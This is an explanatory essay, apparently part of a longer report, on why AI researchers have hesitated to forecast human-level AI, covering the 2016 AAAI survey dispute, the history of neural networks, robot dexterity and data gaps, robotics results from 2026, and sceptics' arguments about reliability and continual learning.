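
In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a survey. The AAAI sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field, and their answers were anonymous. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything, including scientific invention, good judgement and dealing with people. Superintelligence in this sense is a much higher standard than human-level AI.

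Eighty fellows, or 41%, replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years. Six (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) never. Etzioni published the results under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, and he described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Russell, who was one of the 54, replied with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Bostrom's argument also did not depend on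 human-level AI arriving soon, and he wrote explicitly in his book that he was not claiming it would. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's reasoning would also mean people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

They were right that the poll could not support its headline. Their own suggested headline, that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, also overstates the data. The poll had no option for fellows who thought superintelligence was likely but not certain, and those fellows would presumably have picked a date.

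Dafoe and Russell also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example is hand-picked, and nobody keeps a list of the inventions that were called impossible and never built. It does count against confident denials like Rutherford's, but not against researchers who decline to make predictions.

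In his response, Etzioni maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. The remark suggests what at least one eminent researcher thought of people who speculated. Etzioni, Russell and Brooks all later served on the panel behind the 2025 report.

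### What neural-network researchers remember

Researchers who worked on neural networks had a different experience of the same decades. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed that limit, but researchers then needed a way to adjust the weights in all of them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a method called backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the network's output to find how much each weight contributed to it. The method needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues at Bell Labs got networks to read handwritten digits, and cheque-reading machines used the technology from 1996, but the approach stayed marginal until the 2010s.

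Neural networks then succeeded quickly. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took only months to match a speech transcription system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and two other students entered a network called AlexNet in an image recognition contest, where it easily beat specialised programs that their makers had refined for years.

Someone who lived through this could reasonably conclude that experts are too quick to write off a method that fails at the scale available to them. The search programs Lighthill criticized gained little from faster hardware, but for neural networks, much of what had been missing was computing power, along with more data and better designs. In AIhub's 2020 discussion, Steve Hanson, who called himself and Hinton optimists, blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on too little data and "ridiculously small" networks, both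 of which could improve with time.

This lesson is biased because it comes from researchers whose ideas succeeded. Artificial life, the study of self-reproducing programs that evolve inside a computer, also attracted enthusiastic researchers outside the mainstream during the AI slump, but it faded as a unifying discipline.

The deep learning researchers who were vindicated do not share a view of the future either. LeCun has the same history as Hinton and Bengio, but he thinks large language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. Having watched one consensus collapse, he may find it easier to believe that the industry is wrong again. Ng also worked on deep learning, and after it succeeded he still placed dangerous AI centuries away.

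### What the caution was worth

The norm had good reasons behind it. Herbert Simon and Roger Schank had both promised results within ten years that took far longer, and a field that depends on grants can't make many such promises without risking its funding. Some researchers also distrust speculation because it draws attention away from present harms, or because they suspect companies of using talk of extreme outcomes to make their products seem important. Conitzer and Russell wonder whether a company gains by telling people that its technology might end humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that even asking about the probability of extinction in a survey promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

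The norm gave only limited protection against overpromising, because it could restrain professors but not the investors who poured money into machine learning after AlexNet, in what Haigh calls a new frenzy.

Researchers' caution about the future did harm mainly because many of the people who understood the systems best left the long-term questions to others. Practitioners could then dismiss those others for not understanding the systems, as one does with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in the Splinter interview. Researchers also had less reason to think about techniques they would soon need. Conitzer and Russell write that even five years before their report, most of their colleagues would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain English instructions, such as a request for the answer that a peaceful, ethical and wise person might give. Companies now use this method,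 which Conitzer and Russell consider brittle.

The norm and the winters are not needed to explain why AI experts underestimated progress. The latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose panel Wooldridge chaired, came out in November 2026. According to the announcement of his talk on its findings, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he was to ask why insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. The same report concludes that scaling is now reaching its limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. That judgement might reflect old habits, but people outside the field have underestimated progress too. Todd found that AI experts had recently expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more, although most of them had not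 worked in the field whose reputation the winters damaged.

### Memory and habit

The winters probably started the caution, since insiders say so and the timing fits. It is much less clear that memories of the winters sustain it. In the AIhub discussion, Hanson said that people's memories typically go back two to five years, and Oskar von Stryk had heard of doctoral students asking why they should look back more than five. These are anecdotes, but students' ages also suggest that many have no memory of a winter. A student who started a doctorate at 22 in the year of AlexNet was born around 1990, after the market for Lisp machines had collapsed, and has only seen the field grow.

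Such a student could still pick up the habit from supervisors and reviewers who do remember, or be cautious for technical reasons like Ng's. Others absorbed worries about the future from outside the field. *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017) describes the author's excitement on coming to AI two years earlier, and growing unease after listening to economists, philosophers and the mass media. This is one person's experience, but it fits the claim that outsiders had taken over the subject.

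Many people who remember a winter were never very cautious. Brooks began building humanoid robots in 1992, in the middle of the slump, and Hanson drew hope from the same history that made others wary. A proper test of the winters' effect would compare researchers of similar age and speciality from countries with different histories, such as Britain, where the cuts of the 1970s did lasting damage, and South Korea, where funding kept rising through the late 1980s. None of the accounts here makes such a comparison.

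A good number of leading academics broke the norm in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, by signing an open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. They had not forgotten the winters in those four months, so they more likely spoke up because of new evidence about what the machines could do. A norm that rested mainly on memory of the winters should have faded slowly instead, as older researchers retired.

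## Why do roboticists think human-level physical skill is far off?

Apart from the memory of past AI winters, roboticists are cautious because their machines still struggle with things a small child does without thinking, even though computers have been beating the best human players of chess and Go for years. In September 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. He did not expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within the next ten years, according to The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

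### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s, and the pattern became known as Moravec's paradox.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these skills, which now work mostly without conscious attention. Mathematics is recent, and people find it hard because they have evolved little specialized ability for it. Minsky remarked that people notice simple mental processes that go wrong more than complicated ones that run perfectly. A programmer can therefore write down the rules of chess but not how to hold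 a glass. Goldberg concludes that the skilled trades are much safer from automation than form-filling jobs.

But evolutionary age is a poor guide to what will be difficult for machines. Recognising objects by sight is far older than chess, and neural networks learned to do it in the 2010s once they had enough labelled pictures. Walking is ancient too, and robots now walk fairly well. The paradox describes where machines lagged in the 1980s, but it doesn't explain what they lack today or how long closing the gap will take. Brooks and Goldberg have each tried to answer those questions.

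### Touch

Companies that build humanoid robots hope to sell a machine that can take over a person's job without changes to the workplace, which requires hands about as good as a person's. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this within decades, and he gives his reasons in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

Researchers have worked on the problem since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The most common robot hand is still the parallel jaw gripper of the mid-1960s, which has two fingers that move together and apart. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks knows of none strong and durable enough for factories. His colleague Benjie Holson has drawn up fifteen challenges for humanoid robots that any eight-year-old could manage. They include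 hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

Brooks thinks robots mainly lack touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including some 1,000 in each fingertip. Some pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, register how hard the hand is pushing or pulling.

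In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she does pick up, and takes four times as long. She can still see as well as before, so sight evidently does not replace the touch she has lost.

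This example involves one person, who had just lost a sense her skill depended on. One reader told Brooks that a machine that never had touch might learn to do the job another way. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing requires. A worker without touch cannot reach into the inside pocket of a bag, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one without looking.

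Most of the data companies use to train their robots leaves out touch. According to a press report that Brooks quotes, Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up, and trains its Optimus robot on the footage. Figure, another humanoid robot company, also plans to use first-person video, which records where the fingers move but not how hard they press.

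Other developers use teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a neural network learns to copy the recordings. Holson points out that operators cannot feel the forces at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He guesses that the method is accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but would not be enough to thread a needle. Folding a towel also requires little force, and a camera can show whether the grip has worked.

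Neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write prose from huge amounts of data without anyone explaining sound or grammar to them, but Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. For speech, they cut the sound into very short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods from the telephone industry, which had already worked out what a listener needs to hear. For pictures, they used convolutional networks, whose design imitates cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Text was already a way of recording language, and they broke it into common pieces of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, store it and replay it to someone else.

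Brooks's argument works best against training on ordinary video alone. He says he doesn't object to adding other kinds of sensor, so his title is broader than his argument. He also praises an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. As the person handles objects with the robot hand, its touch sensors record the contact and the person feels the force at its joints. If projects like this succeed, the disagreement will be about timing. Brooks expects years of research before solid laboratory demonstrations, and years more before useful products.

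### Why walking robots are dangerous to stand near

Brooks also objects to legs. People walk on springy tendons that store energy at each step and return it at the next. Today's humanoids are much stiffer and keep their balance with powerful motors. When one begins to tip, the motors put a lot of energy into the legs, which normally push against the ground and shed the excess within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing freely and hit anyone nearby.

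People who have stood safely beside a half-size humanoid may underestimate this danger. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by 2³, or eight. Its limbs then carry eight times as much energy at the same speed, the figure Brooks gives. A fall releases sixteen times as much energy, because the extra weight drops from twice the height.

A reader who appears to work for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics replied that factories can keep robots separate from people, as they already do with other machines. The reader called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure "conservative". Brooks answered that all future timelines are conservative "until they are not".

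The danger is a serious obstacle to humanoids that would help old people out of bed. It has less to do with human-level skill, because a robot with good hands can move on wheels instead of legs. Brooks, whose own company sells wheeled robots, expects future humanoids to have wheels.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg also thinks that robots lack the right data, and he has estimated how much is missing. In an August 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, he accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions when.

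He begins with the text and images that companies use to train models on both language and pictures, which one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view. A rough check for text alone gives a similar figure. At 240 words a minute, day and night, a person would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is close to the amount of text used to train leading models in 2024.

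Robots instead need video matched with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such collection that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had gathered in less than a year. At one year of data per year, matching the language models' training data would take 100,000 years.

Anyone who treats this as a forecast must assume that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a language model, that an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of reading, that collection never speeds up, and that no other source of data helps. Goldberg argues at length only for the last assumption. He says simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it gets friction and soft materials slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would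 fill only about a third of the gap even if two-dimensional video captured every movement exactly.

### Closing the gap

Data collection could speed up a great deal. Companies running 10,000 robots all year would gather 100,000 robot-years of data in ten years. Even if they collected only one robot-year of data in the first year, they would reach that total in 17 years by doubling the amount they collected each year.

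People would have to steer those robots, at least at first. The fleet would record 87.6 million hours a year, so the companies would need about 44,000 operators, each working 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, ten years of their work would cost about $17.5 billion, in addition to the robots. The largest technology companies could afford that.

Nobody knows whether an hour of robot data is as useful for training as an hour of reading, and it may be far less useful. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 robot-years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. That is about one package every seven seconds, and a robot probably learns very little about wiring a socket from sorting another package. A year of reading on the internet covers thousands of subjects. Goldberg also believes that physical work is more complex than language. If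 so, robots would need more than 100,000 years of data.

An hour of robot data may also be worth far more than an hour of reading. A reader takes in about four words a second, while a robot can record several camera views and the position of every joint many times a second. It can also try something, fail and try again. Developers can now begin with a model that has already learned from the internet what a cup is and what people do with it. Children need much less data than Goldberg's figure, since a six-year-old handles most household objects well, though a child starts with good hands, a sense of touch and whatever evolution has built into the brain.

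Goldberg proposes making robots useful before they are general. Engineers would combine learned models with older methods, such as calculating which joint angles will put a gripper in the right place. Once a robot is reliable enough to sell, it collects data while it works, and its makers use the data to teach it related skills. This is how Ambi's machines went from sorting packages to stacking them. Like Brooks, Goldberg has a company that stands to gain if he is right.

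### The case for more data

A companion article in the same journal, *Data will solve robotics and automation: True or False?*, set out the wider dispute. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that most roboticists still believe in physics, mathematics and explicit models of a robot's surroundings. A newer camp, with many younger researchers and a lot of investors' money, believes that data will be enough. Its members can cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 blog post by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep outperforming methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge.

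People in this camp hope to avoid paying for every hour of data. Simulated robots can practise in parallel without breaking anything, and Goldberg concedes that some of their acrobatics already transfer to real machines. His objection applies to current simulators, and better ones may come. Figure says its humanoids see and move much as people do, which should let them learn directly from everyday human video. Tesla's use of five cameras also answers part of Goldberg's complaint about flat pictures, since several views make it easier to recover depth, but it doesn't supply the missing sense of touch.

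Another hope is that skills will transfer between robots, which would let the industry pool data from all its machines. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said the company wants to "build the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", as The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) reports. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

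Models of this kind go back to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot movements directly (Lee 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Researchers call such a system a vision-language-action model. It receives a camera image and an instruction, produces the next movement, then repeats the process with a new image, much as a chatbot produces one word after another.

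In autumn 2026, general-purpose language models began to do the same work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and one of its employees connected the model to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes. After five rounds, it painted an impressive copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Kai Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). Jim Fan, a robotics director at Nvidia, said his team switched its system to Astra on the day of release and raised its scores on every benchmark to about 99% overnight, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

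These results cast doubt on the assumption that a robot needs as much robot data as a language model needs text. A model that has learned mostly from text, pictures and code may need only a little robot data. Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, suggests a less surprising explanation in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026): the AI companies have started training their models specifically to control robots. It adds that public results cannot yet show which explanation is right.

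### What robots could do by late 2026

Less than a year after Goldberg used a light bulb as an example of something no robot could do, a humanoid with five-fingered hands did it in DeepMind's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2. The robot unscrewed a bulb in 92% of attempts and screwed in a bulb in 36%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time and managed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. A pair of arms with simple grippers did better at general picking and placing, succeeding 74% of the time. DeepMind acknowledged that handling objects with several fingers remained challenging.

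In November, Parada announced a successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The most striking result, described in 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), came from a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of a bin of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

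Google did not disclose how many attempts it made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because 24 successes in 25 would also give 96%, and a robot with a true success rate of 80% could achieve that with some luck. Ambi's sorters, a mature product, handle about 520 packages an hour and drop a few, so they succeed roughly 99% of the time. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot working at that speed would make about 20 mistakes an hour.

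Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a wider range of skills, but in simulation. Language models controlled a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, on ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice runs and could carry over only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

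Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking the robot to its goal, which every other model also did every time. Those tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The simulation may have caused some of these failures, since Goldberg says simulators get cloth and slippery plates wrong. It may also have helped with some of the successes, which may not all carry over to a real robot.

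Another simulated contest, RoboColiseum, showed a similar pattern in October. Four general-purpose models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the best dedicated one at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. When the testers removed a model's feedback about how its movements had differed from its commands, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Brooks had complained that robots learn to map each sensor reading straight to an action, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by feel. The new models can plan and correct themselves, but very slowly.

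Speed and cost are a problem on real robots too. Playground found that the leading language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark that uses real robots, and each finished task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. But progress has been very fast. On five benchmarks that the firm has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. If that recent pace continued for another year, the leading model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter. The faster estimate is based on a trend of less than three months, and two models released eight days apart account for much of that trend.

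One small experiment also counts against the older engineering that Goldberg wants to keep. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests of a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI. On the harder of two object-selection tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time and a classical control system 30%, though each of Astra's attempts cost about $5. Toropov still suggests combining learned control with conventional code, which is close to what Goldberg recommends. 虎嗅网 reports that most people at the robotics conference IROS 2026 likewise expected general and specialised models to divide the work.

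The results of 2026 are stronger evidence against Goldberg's timetable than against Brooks's diagnosis. Robots improved much faster than the data gap would suggest, but they still did worst with bags, dishes and cloth, where people rely heavily on touch. Slow reasoning, weak hands or poor simulation could produce the same failures, so the results don't prove that a lack of touch is the cause. A good test would compare the same model on the same robot and task, with and without touch sensors.

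### Does human-level AI need a body?

If human-level AI must do nearly everything a person can do, it needs some kind of body for physical tasks, although it could use any available robot. If it only has to match people at cognitive tasks, as in the forecast that Tadepalli discusses, it doesn't need a body to do the work, but it might still need one to become intelligent.

In a 1948 paper that Brooks quotes, Alan Turing thought the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. He decided this was too difficult with the technology of the day. Many later researchers expected that a program could never use language well unless it solved what they called the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect words with experience of the things they name.

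Large language models learned to use language without any experience of the world. Brooks, who has spent his career on embodied intelligence, admits that this was "head spinning for most researchers, including me". One of his readers concluded that if sceptics were wrong to think that language required such experience, they may also be wrong to think that dexterity requires touch. But the same reader saw a difference, since the internet already contained the text that language models needed, and nobody has an equivalent store of skilled movements.

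Language models have second-hand physical experience, because people with bodies wrote the text they learn from, but the RoboColiseum tests show the limits of that experience. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it could not lift it. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Its training data almost certainly included the fact that pots have handles, but the model did not use that fact until the testers mentioned it.

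For abstract work, second-hand experience seems to be enough. Language models learned to write computer programs without touching anything. People also show that intelligence does not depend on skilled hands. Brooks accepts this, noting that many people without arms live great lives. Those people still see, hear and move, so their example does not settle whether a mind could develop without a body. Yann LeCun's position is in between. He wants machines to learn how the physical world behaves, but they could learn much of that from video.

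AI without a body could also help build robots. Among 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between skill at coding and skill at controlling robots, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Programs that outperform human engineers could write better controllers and simulators, so physical skill might follow soon after intellectual skill. Progress would still depend on factories making the hands and on tests with real robots, which cannot practise faster than real time.

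## Why do some researchers and engineers doubt that current methods will reach human level?

Much valuable work can be done entirely on a computer, and slow progress in robotics leaves open whether today's methods could match people at all of it. Those methods have two main stages. A company first trains a large language model on text. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the patterns behind successful attempts. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as it can with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. Developers turn the model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work in a series of steps. People who doubt that these methods will lead to human-level AI disagree about what the obstacles are.

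### Errors that add up

Andrej Karpathy uses the phrase "march of nines" to say that each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as the last. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. At 99.9% per step, it would finish the same job about 90% of the time, or a 1,000-step job about 37% of the time.

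Each nine therefore allows jobs ten times as long at the same success rate. If each nine also takes the same amount of work, steady work should make job length grow exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something close to this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in about 13 months. If errors behaved as in the calculation above, agents would be gaining roughly one nine a year, while Karpathy's team at Tesla gained two or three in about five years.

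Progress can be fast even if each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. Karpathy based his estimate that useful agents would take a decade largely on experience. He had watched other people's predictions about AI for about 15 years, and he said the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". He also told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that progress takes longer where failure can do great harm. He said this applies to serious software as well as to self-driving cars, since a single security flaw could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

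He is concerned with very high reliability, which METR doesn't measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects it to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, but it would start from a much lower level. If the risk of error were constant, an agent that completed half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

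Real agents fail much more often on some tasks than on others. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Greater reliability would help on the tasks with mixed results. Where the agent fails every time, it is probably missing some knowledge or ability.

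Yann LeCun applied the same arithmetic to single words in talks in 2023. He argued that each word a language model produces has some chance of taking the answer off course, so the chance that the answer stays correct shrinks exponentially as it gets longer, and that only a major redesign could fix this.

The exponential arithmetic in that argument applies only to mistakes that nobody catches, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that it ran to 17.4 million lines before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If each of those 17.4 million lines had carried a one-in-a-million risk of an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 36 million. But Lean rejects a faulty line, and the model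 can then try again.

People do a lot of work that no program can check this way, and the AI companies' own records suggest that agents are much less reliable at it. In November, OpenAI published measurements from its research teams in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

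In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared such records with the horizons that benchmark scores would imply for the same models. At 80% success, he put the internally measured horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He found that the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

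Those numbers may be too low, because some of the tasks researchers give their agents may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody could have done 15% of the tasks, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But benchmark horizons are probably too high as a guide to ordinary work. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The reliability argument is therefore much weaker than it was for proofs and well-tested code, but it remains strong for work where mistakes are hard to spot.

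### Missing abilities

Other sceptics think that current systems lack abilities that no gain in reliability would supply. The AAAI's 2025 panel report listed continual learning, memory, long-term planning and causal reasoning among the main gaps.

Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. A new employee who hears on Monday that a client hates long emails will still know it on Friday. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once it is in use. During a session, the model can use anything in its context window, the text it can process at once, but it keeps nothing for the next session unless someone saves notes for it.

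Karpathy compares the knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. Patel quantified the difference using Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its weights held about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while its working memory used about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context window, roughly 35 million times as much. The comparison helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context window, although more storage doesn't mean more understanding.

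In 2025 Karpathy thought that this gap and the other faults of agents would take about a decade to fix. He also suggested a partial remedy, a giant scratchpad that a model could edit as it worked. Developers now use versions of it, and the models in Artificial Analysis's test with a simulated humanoid relied on such notes to learn from practice. Notes are more useful for facts and procedures that a model can put into words than for skills that it can't.

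Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack continual learning. He still thought so on 24 November, after he had come to expect superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". A human editor learns an employer's taste through months of small corrections, which is hard for a model with fixed weights. Models have made less progress on continual learning in 2026 than on any other missing ability.

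Video games may soon offer a good test of this objection. Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen, since people do this much faster than current models. Ege Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. The objection will be much weaker if AI can do this with no more practice than a person needs, but it will still be valid if AI needs thousands of hours of training on each game.

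The doubt that a system producing one word at a time can plan has held up worst, since agents now routinely pursue distant goals. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, so this shows that the systems can plan towards a given goal, but not that they can choose a good one.

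LeCun's case for world models, which would predict the effects of actions, is harder to judge from the same evidence because he accepts that language models excel at mathematics and programming. A new proof therefore doesn't contradict his present view, although it counts against his 2023 formula, which made no exception for mathematics. Robots and other systems that must act on incomplete information will provide better tests, and LeCun's own company will too if its models can do something useful that language models can't.

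### Sutton's squirrel

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further and doubts that imitating human writing is the right foundation for human-level AI, even though his essay *The Bitter Lesson* encouraged the people who bet on data and computing power. Animals learn from experience, without labelled examples or language. Patel quotes him as saying that anyone who could build a squirrel would have done most of the work of building AGI.

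Karpathy replied that evolution must build a great deal into animals before they have any experience, since a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born. Engineers have no practical way to repeat evolution, and Karpathy regards training on internet text as a crude substitute that gives a model a similar head start. Patel defended Sutton's position, arguing that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution mostly passes on a way of learning rather than knowledge.

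Karpathy accepted part of this. He thinks training on text gives a model a lot of knowledge and some general methods for solving problems. In his view, the knowledge may even be a hindrance, because the model relies on what it remembers and struggles with anything the internet doesn't cover. He would like researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the methods.

Language models have now produced a great deal of mathematics that nobody had written down, which should have been difficult if imitation set a firm ceiling. But according to Newsroom America's report, reinforcement learning drove the gains in mathematics and coding, so Sutton can fairly say that his own method took the models past imitation. The results do count against his view of the starting point. Karpathy worked on an early OpenAI project that tried to teach agents to use web pages with a mouse and keyboard.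 It failed because an agent that clicks at random almost never completes a task, so it hardly ever receives a reward to learn from. The same idea works today because the agent starts from a language model, which has already learned something about what a web page is for.

That history is also a reason to be careful with the phrase "current methods", because its meaning changes. In 2023 it mostly meant training bigger models on more text. Companies have since added large-scale reinforcement learning, tools and teams of agents. Someone who said in 2023 that more text alone would not be enough can claim to have been right, and so can someone who said the industry was on the right track. If a company solved continual learning next year by adding a new kind of memory to a language model, the two sides would probably disagree about who had been right.

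### Climbing trees to reach the moon

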